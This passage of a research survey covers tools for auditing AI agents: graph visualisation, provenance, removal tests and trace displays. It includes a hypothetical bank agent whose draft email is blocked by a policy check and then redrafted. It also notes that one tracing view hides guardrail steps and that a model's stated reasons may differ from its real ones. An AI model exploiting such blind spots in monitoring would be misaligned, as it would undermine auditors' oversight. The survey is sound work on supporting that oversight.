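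In *How Do People Perceive Bundling?*, Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked participants with technical backgrounds, who did not know how bundling works, to describe bundled and straight-line drawings of social networks. Participants generally preferred the bundled drawings. When the bundling was tight, they tended to follow false connections, even though they remarked that these drawings were more ambiguous. The routing of the bundles also affected how many nodes they assigned to a cluster. The study was qualitative, so it shows that people make this error but not how often.

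Bach and colleagues asked 15 people without expertise in graph theory to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in small directed graphs, which had 7 to 15 nodes and about 20 to 50 edges. In some graphs, there was no path between the two nodes. People answered correctly 77% of the time with ordinary bundling and 86% with power graphs, and their correct answers took an average of 17.2 and 9.3 seconds respectively. These results may understate the difficulty of reading ordinary bundles, because the researchers loosened them slightly to make the task possible. The researchers did not test plain straight lines, so the experiment cannot show how much harm bundling does compared with leaving the edges unbundled.

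The same experiment tested confluent drawings, which merge two edges only if both starting nodes connect to both end nodes. A reader follows the curves like railway tracks, and any smooth route is a real connection. Accuracy was still only 77%. Many of the errors came from people who found a path but missed a shorter one. When the researchers counted only whether a person could tell that some path existed, the error rate fell from 23% to 8%. Participants' confidence in power graphs varied widely, and many trusted them less than confluent drawings, despite doing better with power graphs.

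*Edge-Path Bundling* offers a different remedy, routing a long edge only along a path that already exists in the graph. In a test on randomly placed, unrelated edges, this method and confluent drawing produced no false patterns, while other bundling methods did. But Bach and colleagues found that when every node in a network connects to every other, the curves in a confluent drawing may suggest a backbone that isn't there.

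Researchers have mostly studied bundling as a way to see a graph's overall structure. Wallinger and Kobourov (2026), in *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, found 444 mentions of tasks in 49 papers. Eighty concerned locating a bundle or reading a basic property of it. Six concerned checking whether a single connection exists, which is what an auditor usually needs, and none concerned comparing two individual edges. Only nine concerned whether a bundle that people see is real. These counts show which tasks researchers had in mind, not how well readers performed them, but Wallinger and Kobourov also conclude that bundling hinders work on single edges.

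### Adjacency matrices

An adjacency matrix is a grid with a row and a column for every node. The program fills the cell where row *i* meets column *j* if an edge runs from *i* to *j*, so edges never cross or cover each other. An empty cell shows directly that the graph stores no such edge, whereas a reader of a node-link diagram has to infer this from not finding a line.

A matrix takes up a lot of space. The 258 ingredients need 66,564 cells, about 97% of them empty. At 10,000 nodes, on a screen 1,000 pixels high, each pixel has to stand for 100 cells, so a spot that looks empty may contain an edge. In a knowledge graph, two nodes can also have several relations between them, so each cell needs several marks or each relation needs its own matrix.

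Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) tested 36 people on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*. All of them had seen node-link diagrams before, and none had heard of matrix representations. Okoe and his colleagues later ran a larger comparison online, starting with a network of ingredients. The expanded version, *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, added a network of 332 US airports and had 864 participants in all.

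| Task | Ghoniem and colleagues, 100 nodes | Okoe and colleagues, 258 and 332 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a node by name | Matrix 98% correct, node-link 67% | No separate test |
| Say whether an edge joins two nodes | Matrix 92%, node-link 66% | Node-link more accurate |
| Find a neighbour that two nodes share | Matrix 96%, node-link 84% | Matrix better |
| Find a path | About half correct with either | Node-link more accurate |
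| Say which of two groups has more internal connections | No test | Matrix more accurate |

The experiments agree on shared neighbours, which a reader of a matrix can find by scanning two rows for a column filled in both. For paths, node-link diagrams did better in small graphs (99% correct at 20 nodes, against 70% for matrices), but they had lost this advantage by 100 nodes. Matrices did better at the highest density, probably because most paths there are only one or two edges long.

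The two experiments gave different results for checking whether an edge joins two given nodes, the simplest thing an auditor might ask. Density probably explains part of this. The densest graph in the 2004 experiment had 3,600 edges among 100 nodes, too many to tell apart when drawn as lines, while the later networks had four to six edges per node. The earlier program also highlighted both nodes in advance. In the later test, participants had 20 seconds and had to find one of the nodes by name in a grid with rows ordered by cluster instead of alphabetically. They could barely read the labels when zoomed out and had to scroll back and forth when zoomed in. A search box that jumps to the right cell would remove most of that difficulty.

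In the first round of the later study, participants finished the path task faster with the matrix than with the diagram. The researchers found that many had given up, and one participant wrote that they had guessed. Short times in usage logs are therefore poor evidence that reviewers find a display easy to use.

Other results also suggest that neither layout is better overall. Okoe and Jianu revisited the 2004 comparison in *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies* and found that minor changes to the tasks and interactions could lead to significantly different outcomes. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) found matrices the most reliable of three layouts, but their tasks included spotting clusters and judging density in networks of 500 nodes, and none required following a path. *MatLink* (2007) describes a hybrid that draws links along the borders of a matrix and highlights connections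 as the pointer moves. The hybrid had significant advantages for most tasks, especially those involving paths.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to show how many items are hidden. With a label such as "25 of 73 manager records shown, newest first", an auditor knows that more records exist and how the tool selected the ones on display. A total alone helps less, because the 48 hidden records might all be irrelevant or might include the only one that matters. Breaking the count down by relation, date or the rule that removed each item gives the auditor some idea where to look.

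Reversible grouping means that a user can open any merged node and see its exact members, with each edge attached to the node it belongs to. If the auditor opens B in the payroll example, they can see that one edge ends at B1 and the other starts at B2, so the path is false. Bundled edges need something similar, such as a lens that separates the lines under the pointer. The auditor still has to suspect something before opening a group, so the tool could also check routes automatically. Before it highlights a route through merged nodes, it can quickly search the full graph for a real one and mark the route as unsupported if there is none.

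A picture of the graph is usually not enough to prove that something is absent from the data. The reliable method is to query the complete graph, in the version the agent used, and show the query with its empty result. Saving the filter rule, threshold, grouping and random seed with the finding lets a colleague rebuild the same view.

These recommendations follow from how the reductions work. The experiments on bundles and matrices did not test whether counts or reversible groups help people catch an agent's mistakes.

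| Reduction | Is every connection on the screen real? | What evidence might be out of sight? | Can the auditor establish absence from the screen? | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes | Anything that fails the rule | No | The rule, with counts of what it removed |
| Degree of interest | Yes | Distant or low-scoring facts | No | Adjustable importance and threshold |
| Expansion from a node | Yes | Facts beyond the last hop or the cap | Only for edges at a fully expanded node | "25 of 73 shown", with the sort order |
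| Sampling | Yes | Most individual facts | No | Use for estimates only |
| Merging into groups | No, paths may be false | Differences within a group | Yes, for paths between groups, if all edges between groups remain | Groups that open, and a search for a real route |
| Schema-level view | Only as a relation between types, if drawn from the data | Every individual fact | Only that no stored fact links two types, if drawn from complete data | Counts for each relation |
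| Summary by a language model | Not guaranteed | Anything the model left out | No | Links from each sentence to its triples |
| Edge bundling | No, edges may seem to swap ends | The course of single edges | Not reliably for a single edge | Separating or highlighting one edge |
| Adjacency matrix | Yes | Nothing, while each cell is legible | Yes for a single edge, but hard for paths | Search by name, and a warning when cells share a pixel |

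## How can a display show which facts in a knowledge graph an agent relied on?

A log can record which facts an agent retrieved and which it cited, so a display can show both. To learn which facts changed the answer, someone has to alter the facts, run the agent again and compare the results. Many interfaces highlight one path without making clear whether it shows the facts the agent retrieved, the facts it cited or the facts that changed the answer.

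Suppose a bank's agent checks payments against a knowledge graph of companies and their owners. The bank forbids payments to any company that a sanctioned person owns or runs. The agent refuses a payment to Harbour Metals, an invented company, and gives this path:

Harbour Metals –majority owner→ Castle Holdings –sole owner→ Martin Keller –listed on→ sanctions list

The refusal is a mistake. The Martin Keller who owns Castle Holdings was born in 1961, and the one on the sanctions list was born in 1984. The software that built the graph merged the two men into one node because they have the same name.

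An auditor who asks what the agent relied on could mean any of four sets of facts:

- The *retrieved* facts are everything that the agent's searches returned, perhaps 60 triples about the company and the people connected with it.
- The facts *placed before the model* are those that survived filtering and reached the text the model read, perhaps 12.
- The *cited* facts are the three in the path.
- The *decisive* facts are those whose removal or alteration would have changed the decision.

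Searches usually return more facts than the model reads, and the model reads more than it cites. It can also cite a fact that no search returned. Its citations may omit a decisive fact. For example, if one of the 12 triples linked Harbour Metals to an old fraud case, that triple might have made the agent more likely to refuse without appearing in the explanation.

### What path exists to draw

Some agents write database queries in a formal language such as Cypher. For the Harbour Metals payment, the query might search for every sanctioned person who owns the company through a chain of majority stakes. A display can show the query, the rows it returned and the triples behind each row. If the agent passes on the rows unchanged, this record is close to a proof, because the database returns a row only when the matching triples exist. An auditor can also rerun the query on the same version of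 the graph.

With this method, errors tend to arise when the model translates the question into a query. A query with no condition on end dates, for example, also returns people who sold their shares years ago, each with a path of genuine triples. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that explains its Cypher queries in plain language and lets users edit them. The paper leaves the problem of keeping dates and numbers in these explanations to future work, so someone who reads only the explanation may not notice that a query tested for a 5% stake instead of 50%. Drawing the query as a graph doesn't solve this, because Li, Appleby and colleagues observed that people trusted query graphs when they shouldn't have.

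Other agents search outward from an entity in the question, a pattern Think-on-Graph established in 2023. At each hop, the model scores the relations that leave the current entities and keeps the best few. It does the same for the entities those relations lead to, then checks whether it has enough information to answer. This is a beam search, and the beam width is the number of partial paths it keeps. A full log of the search forms a tree of kept and discarded branches, one of which is the answer path.

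The discarded branches can make up most of the tree. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) use the example of finding American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. A search with a beam width of three keeps only three of the 97 winners, so it misses any director who worked only with the other 94. Some entities appear in the graph only as codes, such as m.0f4vbz for Adrien Brody, so the model has nothing to judge them by.

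Agents of this kind also tend to check conditions such as nationality from memory. In the same example, the agent wrongly keeps Tom Hooper, who is British. A drawing of the path from the award to Hooper would show only stored facts and omit the judgement about nationality that caused the error.

CCoR, Liu and colleagues' system, searches over relations instead of entities. To find a director, for example, it uses one chain of relations (award winner, then worked with) to produce every candidate and another (nationality, America) to test them. The answer is the candidates that pass the test, and a display could list the rejected ones without much extra logging. CCoR can also use the model's memory when its search fails. In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues label each answer as coming fully from the graph, partly from it or entirely from memory, and an interface could show that label beside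 the answer.

Some newer systems build paths that include predicted facts as well as stored ones. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) fills gaps in a graph by link prediction. A trained model scores how plausible each possible triple is, given the patterns in the rest of the graph, and a language model chooses among the highest-scoring candidates. In a test with 40% of the triples on the known paths to the answers deleted, the system, running on GPT-3.5, answered 77.6% of questions correctly, compared with 62.0% without link prediction. Predicted facts are useful for general-knowledge questions, but a bank shouldn't refuse a payment because a model predicted a company's owner from patterns among similar companies. A display needs to draw predicted edges differently from stored ones and show their scores.

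GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, may give a display no path between entities to draw. A language model extracts triples from a collection of documents, a program groups the entities into communities, and the model summarizes each community before anyone asks a question. To answer a question, the model reads the summaries, drafts partial answers and combines them. A display can show only the chain of texts, from source passage to extracted triples, community summary, partial answer and final answer.

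*VeriTrail* (2025) presents a method for tracing a claim back through a chain of texts. It gives the trail to the source material if the claim is supported, and identifies the stages where the error probably entered if it isn't. If a community summary stated that a sanctioned person owns Harbour Metals, an auditor could follow such a trail back to the passages about the two Kellers.

Other systems called GraphRAG retrieve a small subgraph and give the model its triples as text. A display can draw that subgraph accurately, but any path highlighted in it is an interpretation of how the model used the triples, since the model received them all together and did not have to follow a path.

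### Tracing a fact to its source

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording provenance, describes entities (such as a document, a passage or a triple), the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible, which may be people or software. PROV uses "entity" and "agent" more broadly than knowledge graph and AI researchers do.

For an audit, the most useful relation in PROV is *wasDerivedFrom*. The software first gives a triple an identifier, so that other triples can refer to it, and then stores a chain like this:

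- Triple 1, (Castle Holdings, sole owner, Martin Keller), *wasDerivedFrom* passage 14.
- Passage 14 *wasDerivedFrom* page 3.
- Page 3 *wasDerivedFrom* a filing in the company register.

TrustGraph's *Explainability*, the documentation for a platform that runs AI systems on knowledge graphs, describes a very similar chain. The chain's last link attaches to the group of triples that a model extracted from a passage. The platform also records how it answered each question, so an auditor can trace an answer to the edges the model selected and each edge to its source document.

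The platform's record of the search includes the starting entities and the number of edges found. It gives details only for the edges the model selected, with the model's stated reason for each, which may not be the actual reason. An auditor would probably have to repeat the search on the same version of the graph to see the edges the model didn't select.

A derivation link shows where a triple came from, but not whether the source passage supports it. If a model misreads "sold his stake in Castle Holdings" as ownership, the resulting triple still links back to the filing. The links may also omit the merge of two "Martin Keller" nodes that caused the Harbour Metals error. PROV can express that merge as an activity that used two nodes and generated one, but the software that merged them has to record it.

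### Three displays of the refused payment

Merging by name is common. LightRAG, a faster relative of GraphRAG, combines entities with identical names when it builds its graph, according to *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026). The paper's team, at Deutsche Bank, adds a step that also combines entities of the same type with similar names, so that "Dr. Watson" and "Watson" become one node. This made their explanations considerably more accurate on the story of Goldilocks. But the step compares only names and types, so it would merge the two Kellers whatever their dates of birth.

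An auditor reviewing the refusal could have any of these displays:

| Display | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only path | Three relations leading from Harbour Metals to the sanctions list | The agent applied the bank's rule correctly to the graph |
| Path with sources | A register filing that gives 1961 as the owner's birth year, and a sanctions entry that gives 1984 | The sources describe two people, so the grounds for refusal fail |
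| Path with rejected alternatives | Two birth years attached to one Martin Keller, both retrieved and neither used | The node is suspect, and the agent had evidence of this |

The answer-only path lets the auditor check that the relations amount to ownership and that the arrows point the right way, but it doesn't show the merge. Every line corresponds to a stored fact, as in the false paths that grouping can create. Here, though, the error is in the graph itself, so searching the full graph for the route would only confirm that the route exists.

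The path with sources reveals the error if the auditor opens both documents and compares the details. An auditor in a hurry may see the same name in both and stop checking. An interface could reduce this risk by showing the identifying details from the two sources side by side, especially when a node has facts from more than one document.

Showing the alternatives the agent rejected reveals the error only indirectly. The merging software removed the correct alternative, that there are two Martin Kellers, from the graph before the agent began its search, so the agent could not have rejected it. If the software had also discarded one of the birth years, this display would show no more sign of the error than the answer-only path. But the display helps in deciding what to fix. If the agent retrieved both birth years and ignored them, both the graph and the agent's checks need work. If it never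 retrieved them, the problem is in the graph and the search.

For other errors, the alternatives the agent rejected are more useful to an auditor than its sources. Suppose the graph had kept separate nodes for the two Kellers, and the agent had chosen the wrong one when matching the owner's name to the sanctions list. A display that included rejected alternatives would show the other Keller next to the chosen one.

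### TRACE and InteractiveKG

TRACE, Ramkumar's thesis project, gives users an overview of merged topics, from which they can move to the path behind one answer. It divides a large part of Freebase into 500 communities, which average 2,134 entities and 24,774 triples. Each community has a title of up to five words and a description of up to 15 words. TRACE shows the communities as coloured dots, with similar topics close together. When the user points at a dot, it shows 50 random triples from that community, about 0.2% of the triples in an average one.

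When the user asks a question, a language model splits it into a sequence of relations. A separate reasoning program, from another thesis, then returns exactly 50 entities, the triples connecting them and a path to the answer. TRACE draws the returned path in thick green. The other lines show context, not routes that the program tried and dropped.

Ramkumar tested the paths on 500 questions that needed one, two or three hops. A manual check found that 386 paths made sense as an argument, and 354 of those ended at the right answer. So 114 of the green lines, or 23%, were not valid arguments, and another 32 made sense but led to a wrong answer. The share of valid paths fell from 84% for one hop to 70% for three.

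The user study had 12 participants, all from MIT and familiar with graph interfaces. Each answered six questions, three with a correct answer on the screen and three with an incorrect one. These are the results for the undergraduates and postgraduates combined:

| Hops in the path | Participants who were right when TRACE's answer was correct | Participants who were right when TRACE's answer was wrong |
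|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| 2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 3 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

People did worst on wrong answers with long paths, where an audit display is most needed. According to the thesis's abstract, the interface excels at complex queries, but according to its results chapter, it does well on simple ones and struggles with complex ones. The study was small, took about 14 minutes and did not compare TRACE with any other display, so it cannot show whether the green path helped people find errors or made them too trusting. Participants also complained of overlapping labels and missing edge labels. A missing edge label is serious in an audit, because a line from Castle Holdings to Martin Keller could mean that he owns the company or that he once worked there.

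InteractiveKG, which Kim, Zhao and Ju presented in 2026, turns a language model's reasoning into a graph that stays on the screen. Users can edit the nodes and edges, adjust the level of detail and open explanations in context. The nodes come from the model's reasoning, so they may not match facts in any stored knowledge graph.

In a controlled study, Kim, Zhao and Ju compared InteractiveKG with text-only output on tasks of checking and correcting reasoning. Users of the graph were significantly better at finding and repairing faulty reasoning. Their trust also matched the system's reliability more closely, and they felt more confident and more in control. This is more direct evidence for a graph display than the TRACE study because it includes a comparison. But InteractiveKG, unlike the text-only output, also allows edits, so the result doesn't show how much the graph display itself contributed.

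Editing would suit the payment case well. The auditor could split Martin Keller into two nodes, attach the right facts to each and see that this breaks the path to the sanctions list. The edited graph would show the auditor's view of the facts, so the tool would need to keep the agent's original version as the record. Editing the graph doesn't show what the agent would have decided with the corrected facts, so the auditor has to run the agent again to find out.

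### The removal test

In a removal test, someone deletes a displayed fact, reruns the agent and compares the answers. If the bank deletes Keller's sanctions listing and the agent now approves the payment, the listing influenced the refusal. The test does not show that the refusal was right, since the listing concerned another man.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Its system answered a multiple-choice question about a baby with underdeveloped lungs caused by too little amniotic fluid. The system found a path linking the lung condition to the lack of fluid through high blood pressure in the lungs of newborns, and it chose the answer "an association". The correct answer was "a sequence", the standard medical term, and the system switched to it when the researchers deleted the blood-pressure node. High blood pressure in the lungs had the largest effect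 on the system's original answer, but it made that answer wrong. The explanation for users still called this condition the most important one for answering the question.

Single deletions can give erratic results. In the same example, removing only the relation name from the second triple in the path changed the answer, but removing the whole triple did not. The difference may come from the wording of the remaining text or from chance, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. If an agent refuses a payment in nine of ten unaltered runs, a single approval after a deletion is weak evidence that the agent relied on the deleted fact. The auditor needs to compare several runs with the fact and several without it.

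For a payment, the auditor can simply count refusals. For longer answers, researchers often score the change in meaning. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues define the importance of a node or edge *p* as:

Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ)

Here a₀ is the original answer, aₚ is the answer without *p*, and sim measures how similar the two texts are. The team then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the top fact always scores 1, even if removing it barely altered the answer. A display that colours facts by these scores will therefore always make at least one fact look important.

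Similarity scores can also understate the change that matters most. In *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, Slany, Amling and colleagues give an example of a model summarising a researcher's publications on financial audits. When they removed the part of the graph that identified the researcher, the new summary no longer named her, yet the importance score was only 0.05, compared with 0.40 when they removed the publication. An auditor checking who did something would have cared most about the name.

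Tests of the removal method have a related weakness. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues report that removing nodes identified relevant evidence better than removing words from ordinary text, with scores of 0.62 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they counted a fact as relevant if its wording resembled the answer. By that standard, the fact that Keller owns Castle Holdings might not count as relevant to the answer "payment refused", even though the refusal depends on it. The team acknowledges that relying on similarity may bias the evaluation and suggests having people rate relevance to improve it.

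An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. Suppose the graph also records that Martin Keller is the managing director of Harbour Metals. Under its rule, the bank refuses if a sanctioned person either owns or manages the company.

| Facts deleted | Agent's decision |
|---|---|
| None | Refuse |
| Keller's ownership of Castle Holdings | Refuse |
| Keller's post as managing director | Refuse |
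| Both | Approve |

If the auditor deletes only the ownership fact or only the management fact, the agent still refuses. The auditor has to delete both to discover that the refusal needed at least one of them. Deleting the sanctions listing alone changes the decision, because the listing lies on both paths. A display of single-fact results would therefore wrongly suggest that only the listing mattered.

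Slany and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed different agents' contributions from the material behind a financial comparison. Across 100 companies, the importance scores for single agents did not reliably add up to the effect of removing everything. They warn that overlap between the agents' material could distort the scores.

Deleting a fact from the graph can also leave the answer unchanged if the model already knows that fact, even when the agent read it in the original run. El Khatib and Difallah found that GPT-5.5 answered 79.1% of the questions in WebQSP, a public test set, without a graph. Think-on-Graph with the same model scored 86.2% on the complete graph and 78.6% after they deleted 40% of the key triples. This should be less of a problem with a bank's private records than with well-known facts, but the auditor can check by running the agent without the graph.

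Deleting more facts doesn't always lower a system's score further. When El Khatib and Difallah switched off link prediction, their system scored 62.0% with 40% of the key triples missing and 67.0% with 80% missing. They suggest that the result depends on which triples are missing and which other paths remain.

What a deletion test shows also depends on when the fact is deleted. XGRAG deletes a fact from the material already retrieved and asks the model to answer again, which tests how the model uses the retrieved evidence. If the auditor instead deletes the fact from the whole graph and restarts the agent, the agent can search for a substitute. In the payment case, it might then find the managing director's post, even if its first search had stopped at ownership. Restarting shows whether the agent needed the fact to reach its decision, but if the agent still refuses, it may still have relied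 on the fact the first time.

Testing every combination of deletions soon becomes impractical. For 20 facts, there are 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, but more than a million subsets, and each needs several runs. To reduce the number of runs, a program can find the smallest set of edges whose deletion cuts every stored route between Harbour Metals and Martin Keller, which here is two edges. If the agent still refuses without them, it may be relying on memory or some other fact, or it may tend to refuse in general.

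The auditor can also replace a fact instead of deleting it. A cautious agent might refuse just because a deletion left a gap in the record. Changing the owner and managing director to an invented person with no sanctions listing keeps the record complete, and should lead the agent to approve. If the agent still refuses and names Keller, the name must have come from somewhere else, such as another record or the model's memory.

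## How can one agent's reasoning and actions be laid out for checking?

Tracing tools, which record an agent's steps for people to inspect, can show a single run as a list, a nested tree, a timeline or a graph. All four use the same record, but an auditor will notice different things in each.

Suppose the bank's agent checks the payment to Harbour Metals and then has to email the customer. The bank does not allow staff to tell customers about sanctions matches, so a fixed program checks every draft. The whole run takes 20 seconds.

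| Step | Kind | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *plan* | Model call | 0–3 | The agent decides to look up owners and managers |
| *search_owners* | Tool call | 3–9 | The search returns the ownership path to Martin Keller |
| *search_managers* | Tool call | 3–5 | The search returns Keller's post as managing director |
| *draft_email* | Model call | 9–13 | The draft says that Keller is on the sanctions list |
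| *policy_check* | Fixed program | 13–14 | The program blocks the draft |
| *draft_email* | Model call | 14–17 | The new draft mentions only "compliance reasons" |
| *policy_check* | Fixed program | 17–18 | The program passes the draft |
| *send_email* | Tool call | 18–20 | The email goes out |

An auditor would want to find the blocked draft, see what the agent changed, and work out which search results the decision rested on.

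### The same run in four layouts

A list presents the steps from top to bottom, like a chat. Laminar, a tracing product whose traces can contain thousands of operations, uses a list by default so that people can read what happened instead of clicking through operation names. In LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, the list is called the Trajectory view. It shows each model response with the tool calls it triggered and their results. The model's reasoning stays folded until the reader clicks on it, and tool calls made together, such as the two searches, fold into one row.

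LangSmith's list can also leave out the policy check. LangChain tells developers to tag their own guardrails and policy checks as "middleware", which the Trajectory view filters out. An auditor reading the payment run would then see two drafts in a row and no sign that a program had blocked the first. Developers can hide other steps with an exclusion key, which hides the step even when set to "false". All these steps remain in LangSmith's ordinary trace view, but the auditor has to think to look there.

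A nested tree places each operation under the one that started it. This is the usual display in LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix, and it comes from general software monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, which introduces an open standard for such monitoring, defines a trace as a set of spans with parent–child links between them. A span is one timed operation. OpenTelemetry lists what it contains, including a name, the identity of its parent, start and end times, and attributes that hold further details. In Phoenix, which the company Arize makes, the spans for an agent, its searches, its tools and its model calls form a tree of this kind. The payment run would look like this:

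```
check_payment           20 s
├─ plan                  3 s
├─ search_owners         6 s
├─ search_managers       2 s
├─ draft_email           4 s
├─ policy_check          1 s
├─ draft_email           3 s
├─ policy_check          1 s
└─ send_email            2 s
```

The tree adds little to the list here, because the main agent started every step. If it had had a sub-agent write the email, the drafts and checks would appear under that sub-agent, showing the auditor which agent was responsible. But nesting does not show what information a step used. *search_owners* and *draft_email* appear next to each other in the tree whether or not the draft relied on the search.

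A tree may also lack the text an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is a shared naming scheme for agent traces, still in development. It requires the name of each operation but makes the agent's instructions and the messages sent to the model optional. A trace that follows the scheme can therefore show that the agent spent four seconds on a draft but omit the draft's text.

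A timeline draws each operation as a bar whose length shows how long it took. Arize (2025) said it added one to Phoenix to help spot timing bottlenecks. In the payment run, the bars for the two searches overlap, which shows that they ran at the same time. The blocked check matters more to an audit than the owner search, but its bar is a sixth as long and takes up only a twentieth of the timeline's width.

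Timing can rule out some explanations of what the agent relied on. The agent began the first draft after both searches had finished, so it could have used either result. If it had begun at four seconds, it could not have used the owner search, which returned nothing until nine seconds.

The arrows in a graph mean different things in different products. In OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path*, they are the parent–child links of the tree, so the payment run would be one box with arrows to eight others. According to *Agent Graphs*, Langfuse usually infers the graph from the timing and nesting of steps, so an arrow there is not evidence that one step used another's result.

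By default, Langfuse also merges steps that share a name. The payment run would have one box for both drafts and one for both checks, each with a counter, and arrows looping between them. The loop makes the retry easy to spot, but merging hides detail, as it does in a knowledge graph, and the reader cannot tell from the picture which draft went to the customer. An expanded mode gives every call its own box and unrolls the loop. Kabardin (2026) adds in *Graph View* that Langfuse now draws the same trace the same way every time, which avoids the reshuffling of force-directed layouts.

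Some research tools try to draw the flow of information instead. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs a graph of dependencies from an agent's tool calls. On a physics task, the graph showed calculations branching from shared inputs and then merging, which is hard to see in a chronological log. Dependencies are harder to trace when one step's output passes through a language model before the next step. Martin Keller's name appears in the email's first draft and in the results of both searches, so matching the text cannot show which search the model relied on.

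| Layout | What stands out in the payment run | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| List | The wording of the two drafts, one after the other | The policy check, if the list filters it out, and the overlap of the searches |
| Nested tree | The agent that started each step | Which results a step used |
| Timeline | The overlapping searches and the slow owner search | Short steps, such as the blocked check |
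| Graph with merged steps | The loop between drafting and checking | Which draft and which check came last |
| Graph with one box per call | The order of the steps, or their dependencies | The text inside each box, and how the tool chose the arrows |

An auditor can use more than one layout. Langfuse (2025) lets users switch between a tree and a timeline, and OpenSearch shows a tree, a timeline and a graph together, highlighting the selected step in all of them. For the payment run, a sensible order would be to find the retry in the graph, read both drafts in the list, and open the tree for any steps the list had filtered out.

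### ReTrace: dividing reasoning into phases

None of these layouts helps much when a single model call contains thousands of words of reasoning. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. The paper's tool divides such a trace into labelled phases. It works on traces from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few reasoning models whose full traces were available at the time.

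1. A program splits the trace at line breaks and numbers the pieces, which ReTrace calls steps.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorts consecutive steps into phases and subphases, labels them and writes a summary of each.
3. A program checks the format of Gemini's reply and puts the original text back under the labels.
4. The interface draws the phases, with the summaries on top and the original text underneath.

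The phases come from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 by Sara Vera Marjanović and colleagues, who checked their categories against human annotations. The model defines the problem, works out a first solution, usually goes back to verify or refine it, and then gives its final answer. Subphases are finer categories, such as "Try Alternative" or "Abandonment".

In the paper's example, a model works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. She has $50 and gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. The model reaches this answer in the second phase and then rechecks it several times. ReTrace labels one passage that repeats the arithmetic and another that rereads the question as "Correction", although neither changes anything. The scheme has a separate label, "Re-examine", for rechecking without progress. An auditor who read only the labels might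 conclude that the model had made a mistake and fixed it, but could open the original text and see that it had not.

ReTrace has two layouts. "Space-Filling Nodes" shows the phases as four coloured blocks that expand when clicked. The blocks start at the same size however much text they contain, and Felder and colleagues acknowledge that this may give a false impression of each phase's importance. The "Sequential Timeline" runs from left to right and gives each phase a length proportional to its number of steps, so a short but important phase can be hard to notice or click.

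The team had also tried a node-link version. Four experts compared it with early versions of the other two layouts and with the raw text. One liked its arrows, but the others preferred the clearer reading order of the timeline or the blocks, and the team dropped it. In dense traces, its crossing lines and scattered positions offered no advantage. That result makes sense for reasoning text, which rarely branches. It is weaker evidence about agents that run several searches at once, which Felder and colleagues suggest may need trees and graphs.

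They then tested the two remaining layouts with 18 people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. Each person read three traces, one as raw text and one in each layout, and the team varied the order and which trace appeared in which layout. The traces came from an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, a question about dates in a medieval war, and a logic puzzle about four houses. Participants described the model's strategy, looked for places where it checked its own work, and judged whether its answer was right.

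| Measure | Raw text | Timeline | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the strategy, from 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ways of checking that participants identified (median) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in estimating the share of reasoning spent on verification (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points* |
| Participants who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 8 | 13 |
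| Participants who judged the answer correctly | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4 | 6* | 5 |
| Workload score, lower is better (median) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5* |

\* Statistically significant difference from raw text

The largest improvement is the least informative, because both layouts showed the share of steps in each phase and participants only had to read a number off the screen. The correct answer also seems to have come from the labels that Gemini assigned. Someone who read the raw text carefully but disagreed with Gemini about which steps were solving and which were verifying would have been scored as less accurate.

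The better summaries are more relevant to an audit. Two researchers scored them without knowing which display each participant had used. The display's phase summaries must have helped, but the display did not simply supply the answer. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Others were surprised by how much of the reasoning was rechecking.

People did not get better at judging whether the answer was right. They had almost no room to improve, because the questions were easy enough to work out unaided (the one about hair clips requires adding 48 and 24). Completion times did not differ significantly either. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring the new displays, or that the extra clicking cancelled out any time saved.

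The timeline had the lowest score for finding the step where the model became confident, even though it showed the sequence most clearly. Four people using the new layouts chose a much earlier step than the expected one. One participant pointed out that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase, so some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect a reasonable reading of the question.

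Eleven participants liked the blocks best, six the timeline and one the raw text. ReTrace therefore seems to make a long trace easier to understand, but the study cannot show that it helps people catch a wrong answer. ReTrace also does not test whether the written reasoning led to the answer.

### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

Kim and colleagues built LEDGER to trace a claim back to its evidence. The tool works alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and builds its graph in stages.

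1. *Capture.* Codex triggers a small program at set moments, such as before and after a tool call or when the agent asks for permission. The program logs the event and copies the transcript unchanged. Since this method can miss some tool calls, LEDGER treats the transcript copy as its main source.
2. *Trace Records.* Fixed rules sort the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other kinds of record, each with a link to the original. If a row is missing or in an unfamiliar format, LEDGER notes the gap instead of silently dropping the row.
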